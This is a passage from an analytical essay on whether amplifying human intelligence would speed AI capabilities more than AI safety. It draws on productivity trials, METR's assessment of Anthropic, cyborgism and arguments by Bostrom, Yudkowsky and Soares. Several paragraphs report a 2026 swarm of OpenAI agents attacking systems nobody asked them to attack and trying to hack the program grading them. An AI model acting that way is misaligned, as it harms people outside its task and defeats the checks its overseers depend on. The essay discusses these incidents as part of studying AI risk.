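| 5 | 10 years in 1 or 2 | 10 to 15% faster | 15 to 20% faster |

These answers can be converted into rough values of σ. With equal weights on labour and computing power, a 900-fold increase in thinking doubles the pace if σ is 0.5 and raises it 20 times if σ is about 0.93. If labour's weight is only a third, a 20-fold speed-up requires a σ slightly above 1. The interviews therefore suggest that σ is near or below 1, closer to Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate than to 2.58. This calculation ignores that ideas get harder to find, which would also reduce the speed-up.

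The sample is tiny, with only five people, whom Forethought found through its own contacts and describes as probably representative of researchers who expect fast progress. They also answered before AI agents did much of the work in their companies. More importantly, each imaginary copy was exactly as able as the employee it replaced, so the overall estimates are about speed and numbers. The question about better-designed experiments comes closest to addressing ability, and its answers range from 10 per cent to five times.

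### Getting more from each experiment

A much better researcher might recognize that half the experiments waiting for chips are unnecessary. Greater ability would then increase what the same computing power can achieve, whereas adding a hundred researchers of ordinary ability would only increase the demand for chips.

One of Forethought's interviewees thought that a few experiments account for most of the value. Suppose a fifth of experiments produce four fifths of the useful results. A researcher who could recognise that fifth in advance and ran only those experiments would get four times as much from the same chips. Nobody could do this perfectly, but dropping half of the less useful experiments would still give 1.5 times as much.

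This kind of improvement can raise the pace beyond the formula's limits. With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, more thinking alone can't more than double the pace. But if researchers were ten times better and also got twice as much from each chip, the pace would be multiplied by 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5/2), or about 3.3. *AI 2027*, a forecast of very fast AI progress, depends on a similar improvement. *TastyBench*, a test of research judgement, quotes the forecast's claim that progress would run into "sharply diminishing returns" without better selection of experiments.

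Running small experiments is the other way to save computing power. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson treats it as crucial whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, someone who could draw reliable conclusions from experiments a thousandth of full size could run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size experiment. They hold this skill constant, but more intelligent people might be better at it.

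Greater intelligence may not help researchers much when an effect is absent from small models. One interviewee gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Even a very intelligent researcher who tested the method only on the small models would have dropped it. A good theory of why the method works might have predicted its success at larger scales, but AI researchers have few theories that good.

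It is also hard to tell who has good judgement. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals that an AI model had written. Before any discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when they had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident, and to 77 per cent when the two proposals' scores were also far apart.

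Judgement could still make a difference despite the low agreement, because a few of the researchers may have been right. But a company that hired someone with exceptional judgement might not notice, and might keep allocating its chips by committee. The proposals were also about safety, where success is harder to measure than in work on faster training methods.

### How much better the best researchers are

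William Shockley, one of the two future Nobel laureates whom Terman had turned away, found in a 1957 paper, *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, that some scientists published at least 50 times as much as others. He explained this by arguing that publishing requires several abilities whose effects multiply, such as finding a good problem, making progress on it and knowing when to stop. Someone who is 50 per cent better at each of eight such abilities will publish 1.5^8, or about 26, times as much. By the same reasoning, someone who improves by 50 per cent at only one of them will publish only 50 per cent more. Amplification that raised test scores but not persistence or willingness to take criticism could therefore have a disappointing effect. The number of papers is also a poor measure of a scientist's output, since the head of a laboratory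 may sign every paper it produces.

Estimates of how much researchers' ability affects AI progress are mostly guesses. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) assumes that the best researchers are three standard deviations above the median, and that their choice of experiments is worth about 3.7 times the median researcher's. This value multiplies by 3.7 again for every three additional standard deviations, so someone nine above the median would be about 50 times as good at choosing experiments, although the model also includes a limit that slows this growth. A survey of 12 people gives some support for the shape of the curve within the human range. The standard deviations are measured among AI researchers, so they can't be converted into IQ points.

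For AI systems, a gain in capability can be roughly converted into an equivalent increase in the number of copies. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score, and figures in Cunningham and colleagues' paper imply that one extra point is equivalent to running 16 to 35 per cent more copies. They warn that the underlying estimate is old and combines two studies of different tasks. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that on some problems no number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius. Ho and Whitfill say there is very little data on whether making researchers twice as smart is as good as having twice as many.

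The huge pay offers of 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence that a few people are worth hundreds of others. In 2025, the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year. A company that spends $10 billion a year on chips would earn that back if he helped it get about 0.6 per cent more out of them. Such pay can be sensible even if he is only slightly better than the next candidate, and part of it may be the price of keeping him away from a competitor. The offers do suggest that good researchers become more valuable as companies buy more chips.

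### How far ahead AI would get

Ideas get harder to find as research advances, which works against a faster pace of research. Economists measure the balance with the returns to research effort, r. If doubling the effort eventually doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1, and if it quadruples the efficiency, r is 2. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers to measure effort and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI. The estimates are very uncertain, with 90 per cent intervals of about 1.1 to 3.2 for language models and 0.4 to 2.7 for another branch. Paper counts also miss ideas from elsewhere, such as the computer vision techniques now used in language models. When Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's spending and staff numbers instead, they got an r of about 0.96.

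These values apply if thinking and computing power grow together. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if only thinking grows, and computing power has a weight of two thirds, the returns fall to a third of these values, which puts all their estimates below 1.

The threshold of 1 matters once AI does the research itself, because better software then means more or better researchers, who improve the software again. Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three branches and leave out limits on computing power. In their calculation, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times faster than today. With the same numbers but a weight of only a third for labour, each doubling takes about 46 per cent longer than the last, and the acceleration fades. Cunningham and colleagues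 estimate that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger.

Enhanced people don't get this feedback, because better software doesn't make them any more intelligent. They would give AI a one-off lead, as in the earlier calculation for the American economy:

lead = ln(increase in effort) / ln(yearly growth in effort)

Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has been tripling every year. With a weight of a third on labour and a σ of 1, effort would rise by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26, if every AI researcher became twice as able. That would put AI about two and a half months ahead. If every researcher became ten times as able, AI would be a little over eight months ahead.

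Effort can't keep tripling every year until today's embryos grow up, since 20 years of that would multiply it by about 3.5 billion. If growth slowed to 20 per cent a year, doubling everyone's ability would put AI development about 15 months ahead, and a tenfold improvement would put it about four years ahead. Amplification would therefore have the largest effect if AI development had slowed down, which is also when enhanced children would have time to become researchers. All these leads would be longer if more able people also got more from each chip.

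If AI has already automated research by the time enhanced people join the field, they might hardly affect the pace of progress. Whitfill and Wu count research labour by adding human researchers and AI copies together. By that count, a company with 4,000 human researchers and 2 million AI copies would gain only 0.2 per cent more labour if all its human researchers became twice as able. Two million is the low end of what Chan and colleagues estimate one leading developer could run. The gain would be larger if people still chose the direction of research and the copies depended on those choices.

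### Red and Blue research

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen places AI research on a rough scale from "Red" to "Blue". Red research scales up ideas that have already had some success in huge training runs, with a lot of money and publicity. Blue research is a search for new concepts and may require only an ordinary computer and people to discuss them with. He thinks Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given moment, while Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run.

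He expects intelligence to speed up Blue research more directly, because Blue research is held back mostly by a lack of difficult ideas. In the formula, this means a higher weight on labour. If the weight were 0.9 for Blue research and 0.3 for Red, and σ were 1, researchers who were ten times better would make Blue research about eight times as fast and Red research only twice as fast. He also suspects that very intelligent people like technical puzzles they can work on alone. And many small Blue groups work in isolation, so a new idea that let them combine their results could lead to sudden progress.

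Money and status attract people to Red research. Enhanced children would grow up hearing warnings about AI, but they would also see what AI companies pay. Benson-Tilsen observes that people keep joining these companies despite the warnings. The companies might recruit enhanced people in particular. They might also hurry to finish before enhanced people could overtake or stop them, in which case amplification would speed up AI before any enhanced child had done any research. He lists all this as possible harms, and says that parts of the list don't match what he believes.

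If he is right about both ability and money, the money would draw enhanced people towards the work where their ability speeds up AI less. That would make amplification less dangerous than if they all followed their curiosity into Blue research. But the two kinds of work are hard to separate, because large companies also pay people to look for new ideas.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, took a good idea and few chips to invent, but companies then needed enormous numbers of chips to get its full benefit. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in 2017, and their largest model trained for three and a half days on eight chips, which was cheap even then. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer's advantage over older designs is fairly small in small models and large in big ones.

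The evidence that more able people discover more probably applies better to Blue research than to Red research. Much of it concerns mathematicians, who can usually test an idea without waiting for access to computer chips.

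## AI tools as a way of amplifying researchers

Embryo selection would take decades to produce a single researcher, but AI tools already amplify the people who build AI. Anthropic's staff guess that AI makes them about 12 times faster at their jobs, though the company's models seem to be improving only about twice as fast as before.

In tool-based amplification, a person decides what to work on and judges the results, and AI does some of the work in between. Under full automation, research would go just as well without people. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. But research could speed up a great deal before full automation. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (May 2026) criticised the company for overlooking this possibility.

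### A team that improved its own tools

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that would improve a set of tools, use them to improve the tools further, and after a rapid burst of improvement be able to "take over the world". In *Engelbart as UberTool?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he named Douglas Engelbart as the person he knew of who had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart set out a plan for tools that would help people build better tools, and he had a skilled team to carry it out. *A Difficult, Unforgettable Idea*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts the team's December 1968 demonstration of the computer mouse, hypertext, email and teleconferencing. Although the team had foreseen much of the future of computing, it never outpaced the rest of the world.

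One reason is that the tools sped up only part of the work, so Amdahl's law limited the gain. If the team spent half its time typing, filing and finding things, and the other half thinking, even perfect tools for the first half could at most have doubled its speed. Yudkowsky made a similar point in reply to Hanson when he called Engelbart's project insufficiently recursive. A mouse didn't improve its user's brain, which did most of the difficult work.

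The team also depended on other people's computers and couldn't stop its ideas from spreading. Several members left for Xerox's research centre in the 1970s, and other companies eventually sold the mouse to the public. Engineers now can't design a modern chip without computers, so tools did end up improving tools, but this happened across a whole industry and took decades.

A tool that does some of the thinking removes this limit. An AI company can also keep its best model to itself for months while its own researchers use it. The company still has to wait for experiments, though, and a competitor may have a similar model.

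### Trials of AI assistance

The best-known trial of AI coding tools found that they slowed programmers down. Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 programmers, who completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models from early 2025. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), according to METR (February 2026), which ran the trial. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* points out that the programmers believed AI had made them faster. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old, but the programmers' mistake about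 their own speed is still a reason to distrust surveys.

A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also been in the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9 per cent slowdown. METR considers these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

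When participants hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most, a trial can fail to measure most of the benefit. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a programmer has five tasks like that and five others that take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI. If the programmer submits only the second five to the trial, the measured saving is 10 per cent. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the work from 150 hours to 55, a saving of 63 per cent.

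METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. But it used only one task, which suited AI well because it is easy to check whether a script runs faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

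### What the AI companies report

The companies' own figures are much higher. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing almost all their coding to AI, and Alphabet has reported that AI generates half of Google's new code. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. METR repeats that figure when introducing an analysis by its researcher Thomas Kwa.

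Kwa argues that eight times as much code implies that individual researchers have become more than twice as productive. His model, published by METR (July 2026), divides a researcher's time between coding and everything else, and combines the two with the same kind of formula economists use for labour and computing power. In the simplest case, where σ is 1, productivity rises by a factor of 8^b, where b is the share of time that coding took before AI. Researchers would now be 2.8 times as productive if coding took half their time, 2 times if it took a third, and 1.7 times if it took a quarter.

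Others at METR disagree with him. If the rest of the work were a strict bottleneck and coding had taken half the time, the amount of code could at most have doubled, unless people were writing code they didn't need. Since it rose eightfold, either the rest of the work isn't a strict bottleneck or much of the new code is worth less than the old. A reply to Kwa's post describes the second possibility, saying that people can now test more product ideas at lower cost but find good ones about as often as before.

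The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

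The estimate relies partly on a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. One explanation is that a period of slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 makes the later rise look steeper (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

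It is harder to say how much of the faster progress came from AI tools. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It guessed that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and that other causes, perhaps including hiring, probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and this guess is right, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. The company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check METR's guess.

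The acceleration could well continue. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold in July.

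### Why the numbers disagree

| Measurement | Result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, early 2025 | 19% more time | The same kind of task with and without AI |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 18% less time | The same kind of task with and without AI |
| Pilot, November 2026 | 1.8× | A newer AI model with an older one |
| Survey, early 2026 | 3× speed, 1.4–2× value | Workers' guesses about work with and without AI |
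| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12× | Staff's guesses about their own work with and without AI |
| Code merged at Anthropic | 8× | Code per person per day before and after AI |
| Progress of Anthropic's models | About 2× | Recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025 |

Some of the disagreement is about what people would have done without AI. METR (May 2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. A researcher might spend half an hour using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a day by hand. The gain in speed is sixteenfold, but without AI she would have made a simple chart instead, so the dashboard is worth far less to her than a day's work. The median answers were 3 times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value, according to Angels Den, an investors' website. Only about 2 per cent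 of those invited replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

Records of actual work can also overstate the gain. METR (February 2026) estimated from transcripts that seven of its own technical staff were 1.5 to 13 times faster on tasks they did with an AI coding agent. The researcher who made the estimate thinks the real productivity gain was substantially lower, because people choose tasks that suit the tool and wouldn't have done all of them by hand.

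Speeding up individual researchers also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The extra code still needs review and testing, and experiments take time to run. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. But the company can't run an experiment until it has chips free.

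The two Anthropic figures might therefore both be roughly right. If research labour has a weight of a third and σ is 1, making everyone 12 times as productive would speed up progress by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. However, the weight is a guess, and the 12 comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions. If staff overestimate their productivity gains as the programmers did in 2025, the true figure is lower, and labour would need a larger weight to explain the same speedup.

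### What still needs human judgement

Testing AI models without human help is another way to find out what people still contribute. Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Again, none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

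The mistakes often involved misinterpreting results. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the setup first. The models in the October round could suggest promising research directions, but they struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

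AI that scores 65 per cent on a task's requirements can save less than 65 per cent of a person's time, because the person still has to check the work and finish it. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, and checking the AI's version takes two. If meeting the missing 35 per cent of requirements takes 3.5 hours, the person spends 5.5 hours in all and works about 1.8 times as fast. But the missing requirements may be harder than the rest. If they take six hours, the total is eight hours and the person works only 1.25 times as fast.

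AI has taken over some tasks that researchers used to do, at least in part. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its October evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. It has also divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The list helps track which kinds of work people still do, although the ratings are the staff's own judgements.

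### Cyborgism

Some AI safety researchers have argued that people should stay involved in research even where AI could take over more of it. In 2023, several of them proposed "cyborgism", a name coined by Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture. They wanted to use language models that had been trained only to predict text, and not yet to act as assistants. Such a model has no steady aim and easily drifts off topic. The proponents saw this as an advantage, since the human could set the aim while the model generated many ideas.

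Their main example was Loom, a program that displays a model's text as a branching tree. The model writes several continuations of a passage, and the user picks one and asks for more. Someone who chooses among 16 continuations supplies four bits of selection each time. This is Ashby's idea of intelligence with the roles partly reversed, since the machine proposes and the human selects. With practice, users should learn to predict how the model will respond. The proponents hoped this would let people think in new ways without building machines that pursue goals on their own.

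The evidence that AI tools amplify researchers was mostly anecdotal. Loom's creator, who writes as Janus, spent about six months working intensively with GPT-3 and found it a great help in understanding language models. But Janus said GPT-3 had not been massively helpful for safety research directly, because it was too weak.

Critics objected that the human would become the bottleneck. Reading 16 continuations of 100 words each takes more than six minutes at an ordinary reading speed, while a model can write them in seconds. A system that picks its own continuations could therefore take a hundred steps in the time a person takes one, and might get further even if it chose worse. A defender of cyborgism replied that better tools could keep people useful for longer, but accepted that fully automated systems would eventually outcompete them.

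For a while, chess programs played better with a human partner. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, largely because the amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust in which position. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing.

The proposal has another weakness, which its proponents admitted. Every choice a user makes in Loom is a record of human judgement, and a company could train a model on these records to make the choices instead of the user. The records become more valuable as the partnership works better. Requiring people to approve each step would preserve their role for longer, but a competitor without this rule would go faster.

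### Whether ability still counts

AI assistance can widen or narrow the gap between an ordinary researcher and a very able one. Suppose a project takes an ordinary researcher eight hours of routine work and two hours of difficult decisions. An abler colleague does the routine work no faster but makes equally good decisions in half the time. Without AI, she takes nine hours and he takes ten, so she is about 11 per cent faster. If AI does the routine work and each of them spends half an hour checking it, she takes 1.5 hours and he takes 2.5, so she is 67 per cent faster.

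Her advantage shrinks again if both then wait ten hours for the same experiment. She finishes in 11.5 hours and he in 12.5, a difference of about 9 per cent. Her ability then helps mainly if she chooses a better experiment or recognises that this one isn't worth running. AI tools make skill at choosing experiments more valuable when they produce more good ideas than the chips can test. They make it less valuable for experiments that need little compute, because an ordinary researcher can run them all.

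A more capable researcher loses her advantage once AI makes decisions as well as she does. She would therefore add the most at an intermediate stage, when AI does most of the routine work but still makes mistakes of judgement like those Epoch AI found. Leading companies seem to be at roughly that stage now, so AI tools probably amplify the ability of today's best researchers the most. Enhanced children would benefit in the same way only if AI were still at that stage in the late 2040s.

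## Whether safety would gain more than capability

People with amplified intelligence would work on making AI safe as well as on making it powerful. The fourth premise of the worry is that capability research would gain more from them than safety research would. That depends mostly on how much safety research has to wait for experiments on advanced AI and how many of the most able people would choose to work on safety, neither of which anyone has measured. The premise seems more likely true than false while companies are racing one another, and probably false during a long halt.

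### Speeding up everything equally

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. If AGI arrived in half the time, and people learned to control it in half the time too, they would be as well prepared as before. Sandberg also observes that speeding everything up equally would change nothing. Amplification can therefore make AI more or less dangerous only by speeding up some things more than others.

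Bostrom uses "state risk" for a danger that adds up for as long as people remain exposed to it. Asteroid impacts are one example, since asteroids will arrive just as often however intelligent people become. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as building the first superintelligence, and depends more on how well people have prepared than on how long the transition takes. Faster progress can reduce state risks by shortening the exposure, but it can increase a step risk by leaving less time to prepare.

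Bostrom thought state risks were low enough that a ten-year delay would add little danger. If natural disasters and wars have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of destroying civilisation, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk. If the extra preparation cut the risk from superintelligence from 20 to 15 per cent, the delay would reduce the overall risk by about four percentage points.

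Whether greater intelligence can make up for having less time to prepare depends on the problem. Bostrom imagines a future weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation. The best preparation would be for countries to learn to live in peace, as those of the European Union did after centuries of fighting. If cleverer people didn't learn this any faster, they would only invent the weapon sooner. He expects intelligence to help more with controlling a superintelligence, because nobody can practise on the real event, and preparing for it takes foresight and theory more than experience.

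If amplification sped up all intellectual work, people would make the same progress on control before superintelligence arrived, but in fewer years. They would also be better at using what they had learned and at improvising where their knowledge ran out. Bostrom suspects they would in fact make more progress on control, because building AI relies more on trial and error than work on control does, and because a more able society is more likely to notice that control is a problem. He tentatively concludes that amplification is desirable as far as AI is concerned.

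### A worked example

Suppose that AGI is ten years away, and that five of those years go on waiting for computing power, however clever the researchers are. Making it safe takes 30 years, all of them spent thinking. If thinking becomes s times as productive in both fields, the times in years are

AGI = 5 + 5/s

safety = 30/s

| Productivity of thinking | AGI arrives after | Safety takes | Safety work done when AGI arrives |
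|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10 years | 30 years | 33% |
| 3× | 6.7 years | 10 years | 67% |
| 5× | 6 years | 6 years | 100% |
| 6× | 5.8 years | 5 years | 100% |

With a sixfold gain, researchers finish the safety work about ten months before AGI arrives. A threefold gain isn't enough to finish in time, but it leaves them much better prepared than no gain would.

The result reverses if safety research is the field held up by experiments. Suppose AGI needs ten years of pure thinking, while half of the 30 years for safety go on experiments that can't be sped up. A threefold gain brings AGI after 3.3 years and safety after 20. A sixfold gain brings AGI after 1.7 years and safety after 17.5. If safety work proceeds at a steady rate, the share completed when AGI arrives falls from a third without amplification to a sixth with the threefold gain and less than a tenth with the sixfold one.

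When the gain in ability is very large, only the waiting remains, so the field with less waiting finishes first. In the first version, where AGI has five years of waiting, safety needs a fivefold gain to draw level if none of its 30 years are waiting. It needs an elevenfold gain if three of those years are waiting and a 21-fold gain if four are, and with five or more it can never catch up.

The example also assumes that both fields get their better researchers on the first day, but children selected as embryos this year would start work about 15 years after AGI had arrived.

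### Whether safety research has to wait

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing AI down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Studying safety on those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, much of safety research had to wait for capability research, and even a generation of geniuses couldn't have done it in 2010.

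He has a commercial interest in this view, since his company builds the models, but one of his examples partly supports it. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Writers on AI safety had warned for years, from reasoning alone, that a system might tamper with whatever scored it, but researchers needed working agents to learn how they would behave in a swarm.

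Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even if AI helped with the safety research. Smarter people could shorten that period considerably if most of it would be spent thinking, but much less if it would be spent testing successive generations of models.

Safety research probably involves both thinking and unavoidable experiments, so the first version of the example favors amplification by assuming 30 years of pure thinking. Its result would no longer hold if even a few years of unavoidable experiments were included.

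### Good outcomes and second chances

Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, argues that good outcomes take more ideas to achieve than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deeply, and what to do afterwards. Making a pile of nuclear material melt down is easier than drawing useful energy from it. He thinks an AI that benefits people also takes more understanding to build than one that wreaks havoc, so extra brainpower should help people who want beneficial AI more than it helps others.

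He adds that they may have only one chance. Someone who only wants a powerful AI can learn from a failure and try again, but someone who wants a safe one may not survive the first failure. Suppose an attempt at either has a 30 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is then 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If more capable researchers double the chance per attempt to 60 per cent, the chance with five attempts rises modestly, from 83 to 99 per cent, while the chance with a single attempt doubles.

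But the people with many attempts would now also succeed sooner, after 1.7 attempts on average instead of 3.3, so the powerful AI would arrive about twice as soon. Safety might also get more than one attempt. The swarm that Amodei describes did little economic damage, and researchers can learn from every such warning before a failure that they can't survive. Benson-Tilsen's argument is strongest if the dangerous behaviour appears only in systems too powerful to stop.

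He also expects amplification to weaken the motive for building AGI. If millions of human geniuses were already curing cancer and designing cheap housing, there would be less reason to risk building a machine that might do the same. This argument might persuade voters, but it seems less likely to persuade a company, which can't own the geniuses and could sell the machine's work for much less than they would charge.

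### The reversal test

Many people who oppose an increase in something would also oppose a decrease. In 2006 Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed asking such people why the present level is the best one. If they have no good reason, they may prefer it only because they are used to it. Bostrom and Ord called this the reversal test, and their main example was intelligence.

tsvibt applies it to AI in three lines. Making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger from AI. It is implausible that the present level of intelligence is exactly the safest. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger. He admits that this isn't really a proof.

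Someone who accepts the fourth premise can reject the first line. A slightly less able humanity would presumably take longer to build AGI, and safety research would lose less than capability research if it depends less on IQ. This position sounds perverse but is consistent. The test therefore shows what an opponent of amplification has to believe, but it does not show that the belief is false.

Benson-Tilsen himself gives another answer in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Laws, schools and professional bodies have adapted to people of roughly the present ability, so they might work less well after a fast change in either direction. That would be a reason other than habit to favour the present level, but it is a stronger objection to sudden change than to higher ability. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, and institutions coped, although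 much of that rise may reflect practice with test-like problems rather than better thinking. Embryo selection would spread slowly enough for institutions to adjust in a similar way.

### Halting AI and enhancing people

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, propose that countries halt AI development and use the time partly to make people smarter. They explain why in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They worry that when today's researchers believe they have solved the alignment problem, the belief is hardly evidence that they have. Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider the problem itself unsolvable.

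Yudkowsky and Soares compare these researchers to alchemists. Believing that one can turn lead into gold should feel different from knowing how, but for centuries clever people couldn't tell the difference. Such mistakes are usually survivable, because an alchemist's failure doesn't kill everybody. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting a clever idea to work when it doesn't.

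Some arithmetic shows why this could matter so much. Suppose one in a hundred plans for a safe superintelligence would work, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good plans and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Of 1,000 plans, ten are good. Reviewers approve nine of those and 99 of the 990 bad ones, so an approved plan has only about an 8 per cent chance of working. If reviewers approved 1 per cent of the bad plans, the chance would be about 48 per cent, and if they approved 0.1 per cent, it would be about 90 per cent. In Ashby's terms, nearly all of the improvement comes from better rejection.

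Some evidence suggests that today's reviewers aren't good at this. In the study of research proposals by Baig, Joren and Benton, experienced safety researchers compared two proposals before discussing them, and agreed on which was better barely more often than chance. The page's own example of good judgement is Einstein, who worked out general relativity by hard thinking long before satellites carried clocks that could confirm it. But he published the wrong equations in 1913 and defended them for about two years. This fits the view that even Einstein's level of judgement isn't high enough, but it also raises the question of whether the next level up would be.

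Within the ordinary range, greater intelligence doesn't seem to prevent this kind of error. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed the research in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and found that people's tendency to favour evidence for their own opinions has very little to do with their intelligence. Someone with an exceptional IQ might not share this tendency, or might only be better at inventing reasons for their opinions. Yudkowsky and Soares are speculating about people who have never existed, and they say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work.

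Yudkowsky and Soares are much firmer that closing the AI companies should come first. Enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve the alignment problem, so they couldn't win a race against an AI industry that ignored it. If Anyone Builds It invites people who dislike human enhancement to support closing the companies anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares worry less about whether enhanced people would want to use AI for good, because these people would have ordinary human brains and emotions. They still recommend starting with visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly and giving them a well-designed institution to work in.

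In the worked example, amplification is unnecessary if governments stop capability research for 20 years, because AGI then arrives after 30 years, just as ordinary researchers finish making it safe. Yudkowsky and Soares want amplification because they suspect that ordinary researchers might never finish, or would wrongly believe they had. Their case would be much weaker if the problem only needed more of the thinking people can do now, rather than better thinking.

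### Muehlhauser's case for slower growth

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, considered the same question in 2013 and leaned the other way. The first of his five considerations resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. He reasoned that amplification would be essential if only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build a safe superintelligence, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build an unsafe one with a few more decades of trial and error. But he doubted the premise. He thought people in the lower range could solve the problem in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and weren't in a race, and that if they failed, they would probably fail for lack of rationality and philosophical skill.

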